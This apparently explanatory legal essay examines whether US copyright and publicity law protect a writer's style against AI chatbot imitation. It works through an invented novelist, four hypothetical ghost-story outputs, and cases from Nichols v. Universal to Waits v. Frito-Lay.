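# Is writing style protectable, and should AI models be restricted from imitating it?

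## What is a writing style, and which laws could govern copying one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in the style of a named author. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a ghost story in the style of a living novelist. A legislature can pass a statute on whether the chatbot may write it, and a court can decide the question if the novelist sues. The company that runs the chatbot can also make it refuse, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in July 2026, according to a Euronews report (Hajdari, 2026).

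Copyright protects the text a novelist wrote. It is much less clear whether copyright or any other law protects the way she writes, partly because people use "style" to mean several different things.

### An author's style

The oldest definition of style, according to Dolven's entry *Style* in the Princeton Encyclopedia of Poetry and Poetics (2011), is how someone does or makes a thing, as opposed to what they make. He adds that people use the word for both one writer's distinctive manner and the common features of a period, a place or a school. Scholars have not agreed on a more precise definition. In *Revisiting Style, a Key Concept in Literary Studies*, Herrmann, van Dalen-Oskam and Schöch (2015) reviewed German, Dutch and French scholarship since 1945 and found six recurring kinds of definition. Scholars have treated style as a mark of artistic value, the overall shape of a single text,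 the expression of an author's individuality, a choice among alternative wordings, a departure from some norm, or any property of a text that a computer can measure. Herrmann and her colleagues propose defining it as "an ensemble of formal features", which can include anything from word frequencies and sentence length to narrative perspective.

That definition applies equally well to a single text, an author, a genre or a period. A dispute between a novelist and a chatbot's developer needs a narrower one, in which an author's style is the set of traits (word choice, sentence rhythm, tone, imagery) that recur across her works. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) adopts a similar definition from the linguists David Crystal and Derek Davy, who treat style as a person's characteristic language habits.

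An author's style, unlike the style of a single work, persists from one work to the next. If a novelist writes one book as the letters of a Victorian clerk, the clerk's stiff phrasing belongs to that book and disappears in her next one. Authors can also permanently change how they write. Hopkins and Riggle (2021), in *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, cite Picasso and Schoenberg and conclude that an artist may have more than one style. They also distinguish what makes a work belong to a style, which is mostly its features, from what makes the style a particular artist's, which is probably who created or developed it. Without this distinction, only the novelist could write in her style. They leave open whether a computer's work can have style at all, but a novelist can object to the resemblance either way.

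Genre is harder to separate from style. A work can belong to a genre just by having enough of its usual properties, such as the isolated house and slowly revealed secret of a ghost story. But Herrmann and colleagues observe that genre and topic also shape a text's formal features, so a trait in a novelist's ghost stories may come from the genre rather than from her. One way to check is to see whether the trait also appears when she writes something else.

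"Voice" is an even looser term. Readers use it to mean a narrator's way of talking, or the sense of a person behind the prose. That person need not resemble the author. Hopkins and Riggle repeat the philosopher Jenefer Robinson's example of Tolstoy, who was arguably querulous and intolerant but whose *Anna Karenina* conveys compassion. A rule against copying someone's "voice" in this sense would be very hard to apply, because two readers could disagree about what the voice is.

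An author's style is at least partly measurable. Linguists call one person's particular way of using language an idiolect. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* describes a common way to detect one, the Delta method, which compares how often texts use common words such as "and", "of" and "the" and expresses the differences as a distance. The article applies the method to short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. The distance from a sample of ChatGPT's texts was 0.92 to ChatGPT's whole collection and 1.49 to Gemini's. Since all the texts covered the same subject, the gap reflects how they were written.

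In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) examine the reverse case, where the same writer covers different subjects. They took Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people, none of whom had reviewed two products in the same category, and used software to measure how far apart the reviews were in style. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. Given one random pair of each kind, the software would place the same-author pair closer together about 96 times in 100. So habits carry over from one subject to another, even in ordinary people's product reviews. But readers might not notice these habits, because computers, as Dolven remarks, pick up features such as letter frequencies that no reader could be expected to see.

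### Four ghost stories

Ruth Pallister, a living novelist invented here to illustrate the legal question, has published nine novels, most of them ghost stories. She writes runs of very short sentences, then one long sentence joined by "and". She uses nouns for things found in kitchens and sheds, and compares the dead to damp, laundry and chipped plates. She writes the same way in her one comic novel, about a council election.

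In her best-known book, *The Ferry Register*, a widow named Agnes Toll runs a ferry and makes every passenger sign a register. A drowned man's signature starts to appear each Friday. She waits up for him, rows him across, recognises his coat as her husband's and burns the register. In the morning she finds a new one, already full, in her own handwriting.

A user asks a chatbot for a ghost story in Pallister's manner. Here are four stories that might come back.

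| Output | What it shares with Pallister's books | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| A | Traits of the genre: a lonely house, an old crime, slowly building dread | Everything else; the prose does not sound like hers |
| B | Her sentence rhythm, vocabulary and kind of imagery | The plot and characters (a night mechanic hears a scrapped bus pull into the depot) and every sentence |
| C | Agnes, the register, the drowned husband and the scenes in their order | Every sentence |
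| D | Whole passages of *The Ferry Register*, word for word | Only the text that joins the passages |

Output B is what people usually mean when they argue about style, and what researchers try to produce when they test imitation. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) fixed seven short descriptions of content and had a model write a passage from each one in the style of every author in the test, which put many of the authors outside their usual genre. Because the content is fixed, a good match has to come from the manner of writing, not from a borrowed subject.

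Output C need not sound like Pallister. A chatbot could retell *The Ferry Register* in flat, businesslike prose and still copy the whole story, so measuring style does not help identify C.

B and D are easier to confuse than they look. Gupta and Ishihara asked six models to imitate individual reviewers, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best. But they found that it reused sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than human authors repeat themselves. A high score for resemblance can therefore come from copying text. A response may also mix the types, such as a story that is nearly all B but includes two of Pallister's own sentences.

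### The bodies of law

Copyright protects how an author expresses something and leaves the underlying idea, method or genre free for everyone to use. This is called the idea–expression distinction. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any idea, process, system, concept or principle from protection, however the author describes or illustrates it. *Copyrighting Style* (Buccafusco, 2025) gives the example of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, where copyright could protect the paper but not the discovery in it. The rule is meant to keep the basic materials of culture, such as the idea of "star-crossed lovers", available to all authors.

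Idea and expression are hard to separate because they are two ends of a scale. "A ghost story" is an idea, and so, probably, is "a dead man who keeps signing his name". A description that adds the ferry, the widow, the coat and the burnt register, in order, comes close to what Pallister created. Her exact sentences are clearly expression. Lawyers use the term "protected expression" for everything on the protected side of the line, including plot, scenes and characters that are detailed enough. In 1930 the American judge Learned Hand described this scale and conceded that nobody could ever fix the boundary on it.

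Buccafusco argues that style is both idea and expression, which makes it hard to place on the scale. Diction, syntax and pacing count as expression because they are how an author expresses her ideas. But "short sentences, then a long one joined by *and*" is also a technique, and giving one writer a monopoly on it would shut others out of a large area of writing. Style also shows across many books, while copyright attaches to each book separately. Buccafusco thinks the scope of an author's copyright should not grow because she writes more books in the same manner. If that is right, Pallister cannot compare output B with "her work" in general and has to name the book it copies.

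Copyright infringement is taking protected expression without permission. In the United States, the owner must show that the defendant copied from the work and that the result is substantially similar to it, meaning that it contains enough of the work's protected expression. Copying can be literal, as when passages reappear, or non-literal, as when someone takes protected expression such as a detailed plot or character without repeating the words.

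Copyright exceptions permit some uses that would otherwise infringe. In the US, the most relevant is fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the harm to the original's market. EU law instead lists specific exceptions, including one for pastiche. An exception must also pass the three-step test: it must be a special case, must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably harm the author. A defendant whose story took only ideas, not protected expression, has not infringed and needs no exception.

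Moral rights protect an author's personal, non-financial tie to a work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1 Digital Replicas Report* (July 2024) identifies the two most common as the right to be credited as the author and the right to prevent distortions of the work. American law protects these rights only through a patchwork of federal and state rules, while French law gives them much more weight.

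The right of publicity, which is separate from copyright, is a right under US state law to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness or identity. Because it protects a person's identity rather than the text of a book, Pallister could invoke it without finding a copied passage. She would need to show that someone had used her identity, most obviously by putting her name on a book's cover.

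Unfair competition law deals with dishonest ways of winning customers. In the United States, it includes claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, against sellers who mislead buyers about who made or endorsed a product. French law recognizes a broader wrong called parasitism, which means profiting without justification from someone else's investment or reputation.

The U.S. Copyright Office asked the public in 2023 whether the law should protect artists against AI outputs that imitate their style. In its 2024 report, it urged Congress to pass a new law on digital replicas, which are realistic but false depictions of a person in video, images or sound. It did not recommend new protection for style because existing laws "may provide sufficient protection at this time".

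### Where a restriction can apply

A restriction can apply when the developer trains the model, when the user requests the story, when the model produces it, or when someone sells it.

Training involves copying books, and copyright already regulates copying, whatever the model writes afterwards. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary of the Copyright Office's later report on AI training lists data collection, curation, training and output as separate acts that involve a copyright owner's exclusive rights. The Office set no general rule on whether training is fair use; according to the National Law Review, it wants each use of a work considered on its own facts. Restricting training is a blunt measure. If Pallister could keep her novels out of training altogether, the model would become less likely to produce B, C or D, but it could still learn the genre traits in A from other books. It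 might also pick up some of her manner from reviews and quotations. A narrower restriction could cover only author-specific fine-tuning, which is further training on one author's books so that the model writes like her.

When a user makes a request, nobody knows yet which of the four stories the model will write. A named-author refusal, in which the chatbot declines because the user asked for a named author's style, therefore blocks the harmless story A as well as story D, which copies word for word. It is also triggered only when the user names the author. A user could make nearly the same request without mentioning "Pallister" by asking for short sentences, kitchen nouns and ghosts like wet laundry.

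Once the model has written a story, a developer can check the text. An expression-level filter blocks outputs that reproduce protected text, characters or plot, so it is meant to catch C and D. Repeated passages are fairly easy to find by matching words, but a borrowed plot told in new sentences is harder to detect. A style-level filter blocks a request or an output because it resembles an author's style, whether or not it contains protected expression, so it would also catch B. When applied to outputs, a style-level filter needs a cut-off for how close is too close, and any cut-off will sometimes block a writer who happens to sound like Pallister.

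When an output is sold, facts outside the text also matter. A reader might keep output B private on a laptop, or publish the same words as "the new Ruth Pallister". Publishing it that way may mislead buyers and trade on her name, so publicity rights and unfair competition law are most relevant at this stage.

Legislators, courts and developers have different powers over these stages. A legislature can write a rule for any of them in advance, including a new right over style or a new exception. Courts mostly rule afterwards, on particular texts and defendants, and must apply existing law. A developer can control training, requests and outputs in its own products, but has little control over what users sell. It can also set rules that no statute requires, so a refusal doesn't show that the story would have been unlawful.

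## Does US copyright protect an author's style?

US copyright does not protect an author's style on its own. Judges have said so many times, including in a 2025 ruling on Meta's AI models. But courts have found infringement where two works shared a style along with other elements, and some judges have counted the shared style against the defendant. Buccafusco finds the federal opinions on style fairly evenly split, though most of the opinions he discusses concern pictures, jewellery or advertisements. The law looks much less divided for prose.

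### What the statute excludes

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, systems, procedures, methods of operation and discoveries from protection, but it does not mention style. A court that wants to exclude style has to treat it as something on the list, usually an idea or a method.

Copyright's exclusion of systems and techniques goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court refused to let the copyright owner of a bookkeeping manual stop others from using the bookkeeping system it described. The Court said that copyright would likewise cover a book on drawing in perspective, but the author could not stop anyone from drawing that way without a patent, even if nobody had done it before. As Buccafusco explains, a patent lasts twenty years and the applicant has to show that the invention is new, while copyright begins as soon as the author writes the work down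 and lasts for life plus seventy years. If copyright covered techniques, authors would get patent-like control over them without anyone checking that they were new.

A way of building paragraphs is a technique, much as perspective is in drawing. Suppose Ruth Pallister, the invented novelist, wrote a manual teaching her pattern of several short sentences followed by a long one whose clauses are joined by "and". Copyright would cover the manual, but any reader could follow its advice. It would be odd if using the technique only in novels, without ever explaining it, gave her more control over it.

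Judge Hand supplied the other half of the reasoning in the Second Circuit's *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Anne Nichols, who wrote the hit play *Abie's Irish Rose*, sued over the silent film *The Cohens and the Kellys*. Both had a Jewish father and an Irish father who feud, children who marry in secret, a grandchild and a reconciliation. In his opinion, Hand described the scale from expression to idea as a series of descriptions of a play, each leaving out more of the plot. He thought what the play and film shared was too general for anyone to own. For example, he said that if *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a writer might infringe by imitating Sir Toby Belch closely enough, but not just by inventing a riotous knight who drinks and annoys the household.

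Prose style can be described in the same series, from general to specific. "Pallister writes plainly" is the most general description. More specific ones mention the short sentences and the long one, then her habit of comparing the dead to laundry. The most specific is a particular comparison in her own words, which is her text. A plot has many levels of detail between its theme and its exact wording, and a detailed sequence of scenes can count as expression even if every sentence is new. Prose style has hardly any levels in between, since a description specific enough to be expression is close to being a quotation. This is probably why style usually goes unprotected.

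*Nichols* did not test any of this. Litman (2015) points out in *Silent Similarity* that the problem in most of these early cases was how a work made entirely of pictures could infringe one made entirely of words. Hand had little reason to compare how the play and the film were written.

A 2004 case about plays addresses the question more directly. One of the plaintiff's plays brought Marilyn Monroe back from the dead to revisit her life, with music by Prince (Litwak, 2004). The court ruled for the defendants before trial and said that "a particular writing style or method of expression standing alone" is not protected. *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) quotes the first half of that sentence, in which the court conceded that similar writing styles may add to the overall similarity between two works. So an author cannot sue over style alone, but a judge may still consider it along with everything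 else. Most of the harder cases depend on how much weight style gets.

### The substantial similarity test

An infringement claim has two parts, copying and substantial similarity, which a plaintiff must prove separately. The court in *Mannion* (2005), a dispute over a photograph for a beer advertisement, clearly distinguished the two.

**Actual copying** is the easier of the two. It includes using a work as "a model, template, or even inspiration". Since direct evidence is rare, authors usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. A defendant who created the second work independently has not infringed, however similar the works are. In a case about a chatbot, evidence that the developer trained the model on *The Ferry Register* would help show access. Style can be evidence of copying even if nobody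 owns it, because an odd mannerism in both texts suggests that one came from the other.

Most claims about style fail on substantial similarity. The court first sets aside whatever copyright does not cover, including stock material (*scènes à faire*) such as the cars and lamp posts in a drawing of a New York street or the lonely house in a ghost story. It then compares what is left.

Courts compare the works in different ways. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has asked whether an average lay observer would recognise the later work as taken from the earlier one. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, uses two tests. Under the extrinsic test, which is objective, the court breaks the works into their elements and may hear expert testimony. For books and films, it compares plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and the sequence of events. Under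 the intrinsic test, the question is whether an ordinary reasonable person would find, without dissecting the works, that the defendant took a substantial amount of protected expression. As Sobel notes, a judge can stop a case that fails the extrinsic test before it reaches a jury.

Two of the eight items on the Ninth Circuit's list, mood and pace, depend partly on how a writer builds sentences, so style is part of the test.

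Copyright can also protect an original selection and arrangement of elements, even if each element is free for anyone to use. In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding of infringement based on a combination of five unprotectable musical elements. A style is also a combination of elements that nobody owns separately, so this rule provides the best legal argument for protecting one.

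### Cases in which style counted

Saul Steinberg's best-known drawing, which appeared on the cover of *The New Yorker* on March 29, 1976, shows the view west from Manhattan. Four detailed city blocks fill the lower half, the rest of the United States shrinks to a brown strip and a green trapezoid, and China, Japan and Russia lie flat on the horizon. Columbia Pictures later advertised *Moscow on the Hudson*, a film about a Russian who defects in New York, with a poster showing the view east from Manhattan to Moscow. Columbia's art director had bought a poster of Steinberg's drawing, hung it in his office and told the illustrator to use it.

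In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1987), Judge Stanton of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He noted the "striking stylistic relationship" between the two sides' pictures and called it significant because "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". People who argue that copyright protects style have cited that phrase ever since.

The judge had evidence of copying that went well beyond style. Both pictures show the view down a wide two-way cross street, although most cross streets in New York are one-way. Steinberg invented his buildings, yet their windows, ornaments and façades appear in Columbia's poster, sometimes in different places. The illustrator even copied the errors in Steinberg's shadows. Steinberg would probably have won on these details without any mention of style. If Columbia had commissioned a sketchy, whimsical poster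 of some other scene, he might well have lost. Nobody disputed that the defendants were free to use the idea of a map of the world as a self-centred city-dweller sees it.

Buccafusco also criticises the opinion for blurring the two parts of the test. The spiky lettering was good evidence that Columbia's illustrator had copied from Steinberg, but it does not follow that Steinberg owned spiky lettering. The nearest prose equivalent of Columbia's poster would be a story that sounds like Pallister and also has her ferry landing, her register and most of her passengers. Such a story would be much closer to output C than to output B.

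In the same year, a federal judge in Minnesota was more willing to protect style. An advertising firm had made eyewear commercials with the actress Deborah Shelton, who had already appeared in another producer's commercials for a newspaper. Although the scripts were very different, the judge treated the montage style, camera angles, framing, hairstyle, jewellery and make-up as expression that copyright could cover. But the claim concerned specific choices visible on screen, in two series with the same performer.

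The idea of comparing works as wholes comes largely from *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.*, a 1970 Ninth Circuit decision. One of Roth's cards showed a forlorn boy weeping on a kerb, with the caption "I miss you already" and, inside, "and you haven't even left". United sold a card with the same words and a forlorn, weeping man. The trial judge ruled for United because the wording was too ordinary to protect and the drawings were not copies. The appeals court agreed that the words alone were unprotected but reversed the ruling because the judge should have considered the text, its arrangement, the drawings and the link between words and drawings together. It found United's cards the same as Roth's in "total concept and feel". A dissenting judge could not see how unprotected words and uncopied drawings could together amount to infringement.

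The Second Circuit said in 2003 that "total concept and feel" is a reminder to consider the whole work, and that a court must still begin by taking the work apart to find what is not original. Without that limit, the phrase sounds like a description of style and could make almost any good imitation unlawful. United had used the same messages with matching pictures on card after card, so under the Second Circuit's reading, *Roth* protects a particular pairing of words and picture. It would not help Roth against a rival that sold equally wistful cards with different jokes.

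A case over Dr. Seuss's work came closer to the question of writing style. In 1995 Alan Katz and Chris Wrinn produced *The Cat NOT in the Hat!*, which retold the O.J. Simpson murder trial in rhyme under the name "Dr. Juice". The owner of the Seuss copyrights obtained an order to stop the book after the publisher had printed about 12,000 copies. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. Penguin Books USA, Inc.* (1996), the trial judge opened the order by saying that the rhymes, pictures and packaging mimic Seuss's "distinctive style".

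The publishers appealed, arguing that nobody could own the verse metre, the invented words and sound effects, the lettering or the technique of the drawings. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises, L.P. v. Penguin Books USA, Inc.* (1997), the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether that was right. It wrote that the order rested on the back-cover illustration and the Cat's tall striped hat, which Simpson wears thirteen times in the book, and not on the metre or the whimsical style. Although the book has a stanza about knives that closely follows the opening of *One Fish Two Fish Red Fish Blue Fish*, the trial judge found no strong likelihood that Katz and Wrinn had taken substantial protected expression from *One Fish*.

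Buccafusco counts the Seuss decisions among those that treat style as protected. That seems to overstate the role of style in the 1997 decision, because the judges said they relied on a character's picture to find infringement. Style mattered more in their fair use analysis. A parody can be fair use if it comments on the work it copies, but they found that the book at issue mimicked Seuss's style without ridiculing it, so the imitation did not excuse the infringement.

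The decision leaves a gap because the judges also said that the publishers could not break the book into separate elements under the intrinsic test. A jury applying that test sees the metre and the invented words along with the hat, and nobody can be sure which of them persuaded it.

### The Marvin Gaye cases

*Williams v. Gaye*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2018, shows how costly that uncertainty can be. Marvin Gaye's family claimed that "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, copied Gaye's 1977 song "Got to Give It Up". Because an older statute applied, the trial judge limited the claim to the sheet music Gaye had deposited, which left out much of what listeners recognise in the recording. The family's expert described a cluster of similarities in the vocal phrases, bass line and keyboard part. A jury found infringement, and the judge entered a judgment of about $5.3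 million.

The appeals court upheld the finding against Thicke and Williams by two votes to one. The majority stressed that it had little power to overturn the jury's verdict, especially since the songwriters had not asked the trial judge for judgment at the right time. It denied that its decision allowed anyone to copyright "a musical style or 'groove'". Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, saying the decision did exactly that. She wrote that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that what they shared was either commonplace or too slight for copyright to protect.

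Under both opinions, nobody can own a style. The judges disagreed about whether the similarities in the case were style, which that rule doesn't settle. The outcome also depended largely on the fact that the appeals court was reviewing a jury verdict. According to a music decision in Open Casebook's *Module 7*, appeals courts have been reluctant to reverse juries in music cases because access and similarity are hard to prove. *Williams* shows that a jury can find infringement based on similarities many musicians would call a groove, but it is weaker evidence that the judges thought the jury was right.

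The Second Circuit reached a different result in *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* (2024). The plaintiff, which owned a share of the rights in Gaye and Ed Townsend's "Let's Get It On", claimed that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" copied its combination of a four-chord progression and syncopated chord changes. A district judge rejected the claim without a trial in 2023, and the appeals court agreed. It accepted that copyright can sometimes protect a combination of common elements, but found that this one was too familiar and that giving one owner control of it would have hindered other songwriters. The court also compared the songs as wholes and found that their melodies and lyrics were different. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

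Under *Sheeran*, a defendant facing a claim about prose can point to earlier writers who used the same combination of traits, and can ask the judge to decide the case before it reaches a jury. The first defense may not always work. Plenty of writers use short sentences, but Pallister's mixture of sentence rhythm, shed vocabulary and ghosts like damp washing could be much rarer than the four chords in *Sheeran*. If so, the defendant would have to rely on *Baker* and argue that copyright doesn't protect a technique, even a new one.

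### The four ghost stories

Output D is the simplest case because it repeats whole passages of *The Ferry Register*. The wording shows copying, and the passages are protected expression. The new text that joins them is no defence because, as Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936, a plagiarist cannot excuse himself by showing how much of his work he did not copy. The defendant's remaining defence is fair use.

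Output A just as clearly does not infringe Pallister's copyright, even if the model learned from her novels. The lonely house, the old crime and the slow dread are standard in the genre, so a court would set them aside and have nothing of hers left to compare.

Output C probably infringes even though all its sentences are new. Setting aside the ideas of a widow and a haunted ferry still leaves the detailed sequence of scenes, from the Friday signatures to the new register. Plot, setting, characters and sequence of events would all favour Pallister under the extrinsic test, and she would not need to mention style. The result could change if the chatbot kept only a bare outline.

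Output B easily meets the first part of the test, since "inspiration" is enough for actual copying and the user asked for Pallister's manner. The rest of the test is harder to meet. A court would exclude the sentence rhythm, the vocabulary and the kind of imagery because they are techniques, and the night mechanic, the scrapped bus and the depot are new. Pallister could point to a similar mood and pace, but the other items on the list would count against her, and a judge would probably dismiss the claim. None of the decisions above found that a piece of writing infringed by sharing only an author's manner.

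The results for A and D are settled, subject to fair use for D. The line between B and C is hard to draw because a chatbot can produce every version in between. It could add a logbook to the bus depot story, then have a dead driver sign out the same bus each Friday and the mechanic wait up for him. The mechanic could recognise the driver's coat as his brother's, burn the logbook, and find a new one in the morning in his own handwriting. The story would still have a bus and no ferry, and every sentence would be new, but it would have become a version of *The Ferry Register*. No single change would have made it one, and judges since Hand have admitted that they decide such cases one at a time.

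Imitating style adds risk in the middle of that range. If writing style can add to overall similarity, as the 2004 ruling on the Monroe play allowed, a half-borrowed plot is more likely to be found infringing in Pallister's voice than in neutral prose. A reader who recognizes her style is more likely to notice the logbook. The defendant would then lose partly because of style, which copyright does not protect by itself.

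### Is the slogan too simple?

Sobel argues that "you can't copyright style" is at best an empty statement. In his account, lawyers tend to decide the result first, then call similarities "expression" if a court protects them and "style" if it doesn't. *Williams v. Gaye* is one of his examples. The judge in *Morse v. Fields* (1954), however, used "style" for something copyright does protect. He wrote that copyright does not protect bare facts but does protect the "style and form" of their presentation, by which he seems to have meant the way one article set them out.

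Sobel defines style as the cumulative effect of many expressive choices. Since the law protects some original combinations of unprotected elements, he reasons, it must sometimes protect a style. Judges struggle with this because they have to explain their decisions, and a style can be easy to recognise but very hard to describe. Generative models are good at reproducing that kind of likeness. Sobel says that he is describing current law, not endorsing it, and that many claims about style would still fail.

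He writes mainly about pictures and accepts that courts find it easier to separate idea from expression in texts. But he adds that this becomes harder as a text becomes more literary, citing Tolstoy's remark that to say everything he meant by a novel, he would have to write the same novel again. That is a fair warning against treating a novel's prose as mere decoration on its plot. However, it supports a claim to a particular paragraph much more than a claim to a way of writing paragraphs.

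The best reply to Sobel is Buccafusco's point that copyright protects each work separately. Several trial courts have dismissed claims for this reason. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), a painter said that a coffee advertisement had taken the "core" of her art, its overlapping coloured rays and shapes, without closely copying any one painting. The judge answered that she was describing her style or ideas. Pallister would face the same problem with output B, because her style is recognisable only across several books.

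Sobel replies that the limit is less firm than it looks. No appeals court has endorsed it for artistic style in a binding opinion, and judges often look across several works when the claim is about a character. One court protected James Bond based on traits developed over sixteen films. Sobel also imagines a painter who publishes 500 paintings in a single book, which makes the book the work. If "work" can be defined that broadly, he says, the real limit has to come from the line between idea and expression.

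The example is weaker than it seems because Sobel assumes the point in dispute, that a jury could find the new picture substantially similar to the book. If Pallister's publisher printed all nine novels in one volume, a court could compare output B with the whole volume, but it would only find more examples of her technique.

Buccafusco gives practical reasons to keep the limit. Authors sell their copyrights, sometimes to different buyers. The studio that sued over James Bond did not own two of the Bond films, so it is unclear why it should have owned the style of the series. In another case, a wildlife artist sold the copyright in a painting of cardinals, painted cardinals again and had to defend himself against the new owner. If style came with the copyright, Pallister could sell her first three novels and lose the right to write in her own style. Buccafusco also objects that protecting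 recognisable styles would give famous authors broader rights than unknown ones, although nothing in the statute ties the scope of a copyright to fame.

Buccafusco would stop asking whether style is idea or expression, and would find infringement only when the defendant copies both the formal features of a work and the subject to which the author applied them. Under that rule, output B is lawful because Pallister never wrote about a bus depot. Output C is a harder case because it takes the whole subject and none of the wording. It infringes only if a court counts detailed scenes and characters among the formal features. Buccafusco lists character and pacing as formal features of literature, so he can probably reach that result. But the court would then face the same problem Hand did, because it would have to decide how detailed a plot must be before it counts as form.

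Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, argues that generative AI strains both the idea–expression distinction and the substantial similarity test, because people increasingly supply the question while the machine supplies the expression. Yi (2026), in *When Style Becomes Substance*, takes that strain as a reason to reconsider protection for visual artists. Yi acknowledges that American courts have commonly rejected claims to style, and proposes borrowing from the law on buildings. Copyright covers a building's overall form and its arrangement of spaces and elements, but not standard features such as arches and columns. Under Yi's proposal, a painter's arrangement of brushstrokes and colours could be treated the same way. However, the law on buildings protects only individual designs, so an architect can sue someone who copies her house but not someone who designs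 a different house in her style.

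## Can US authors stop the use of their names or identities in AI imitations?

US authors can often stop a business from using their names to sell something. If a publisher sold output A, the generic ghost story, as "the new Ruth Pallister", Pallister would have a strong claim even though nothing in the story is hers. She would probably have none if the publisher sold output B, which sounds just like her, without mentioning her.

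### What an author has to prove

The right of publicity varies by state, which is one reason people have proposed a federal right against AI impersonation. *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Berman, 2026), a complaint against the owner of the writing tool Grammarly, lists what a plaintiff must show under California's judge-made law: that the defendant used her identity, turned her name or likeness to its own advantage, did so without her consent, and injured her. She does not have to show that anyone was fooled.

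California and New York also have statutes on the use of a person's identity, but neither lists writing style among the things it covers. California's covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness. New York's covers a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice when someone uses it for advertising or trade.

False endorsement is a federal claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, which makes a seller liable for using a name, symbol or device in a way likely to confuse people about whether someone else is connected with a product or approves of it. Judge William Orrick listed the claim's two elements in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024): the plaintiff must have a protectable interest in the mark, which for a celebrity can be her name, and the defendant's use must be likely to confuse consumers.

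A chatbot company that advertised "your own Ruth Pallister (not approved by Ruth Pallister)" might avoid liability for false endorsement, because buyers could see from the disclaimer that she had not approved the product. She would still have a publicity claim, because the company used her name without her consent.

### Two imitated singers

The case law that authors would most like to use is about singing. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, was preparing nineteen television commercials with popular songs of the seventies. It tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes for the ten songs where it couldn't. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance". Ford had a licence for the song, and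 the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but thought no law forbade it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988). Noonan explained that California's statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own and "likeness" meant a visual image, but that the common law did. It had already protected a racing driver whose distinctively decorated car appeared in a cigarette commercial, although viewers could not make out his face. Noonan limited the ruling to the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice in order to sell a product. He declined to say that every imitated voice in an advertisement is unlawful.

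Soon afterwards, Tom Waits sued over a radio commercial for Doritos that the agency Tracy-Locke had based on his song "Step Right Up", a parody of advertising. Waits was known for refusing to do commercials, so the agency hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of him. The musical director warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. An executive called a lawyer but told him only that the music had the same "feeling" as Waits's. The commercial ran on more than 250 stations, and a jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for the use of his voice.

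In the appeal in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.*, the defendants argued that they had copied Waits's style, which nobody owns, and objected that the trial judge had refused to explain the difference between style and voice to the jury in detail. Boochever (1992) rejected this objection because the jurors had heard enough to tell the two apart. The trial judge had told them that listeners must have believed Waits was singing, not merely been reminded of him, and Waits's own lawyer had conceded that anyone could copy his style.

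Waits had also sued for false endorsement, and on that claim the jurors could consider his singing style, songwriting style and manner of presentation when they decided whether the commercial would confuse people. The Ninth Circuit upheld that verdict too, though it struck out a separate $100,000 award because it compensated Waits twice for the same loss. The court also held that a celebrity can bring such a claim without competing with the defendant, which helps novelists because they rarely compete with software companies in the ordinary sense.

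### From a singing voice to a prose style

An author trying to extend these cases would start with the racing car case, which shows that an identity can include things outside a person's body. The Ninth Circuit later went further and let the game-show host Vanna White sue over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a board like the one on her programme. Ruth Pallister might argue that a paragraph in her style identifies her in the same way. A dissenting judge in White's case objected that advertisers could now be liable just for reminding the public of a celebrity.

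A novelist's strongest case over style alone would probably be against an advertiser. Suppose a damp-proofing company published an advertisement in very short sentences about a dead aunt and a wet tea towel, and readers assumed that Pallister had written it. The company would have used the public's recognition of her to sell something unrelated to fiction, much as Ford used an imitation of Midler's voice to sell cars.

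Output B is a much weaker case because the imitation is the product and is not used to advertise anything else. Noonan wrote that the purpose of using someone's identity is central, and that a use is immune if it is "informative or cultural". A ghost story is clearly cultural. Recognition is also a problem. Noonan protected voices because we know a friend on the telephone after a few words, but few readers could name a novelist that quickly. The software Gupta and Ishihara used can detect a reviewer's habits, but a claim about identity requires people to recognise the person.

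Preemption is a bigger obstacle. Federal copyright law displaces state claims that cover the same subject matter as copyright and assert an equivalent right. Midler's claim avoided preemption because a voice, unlike a recording of it, is not "fixed" in any medium and so falls outside copyright. Nancy Sinatra sued Goodyear over a commercial that used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" with singers who imitated her. She lost in 1970 because Goodyear had paid the copyright owner for the song and its arrangements. Noonan said Midler would have failed in the same way if she had claimed rights in the song.

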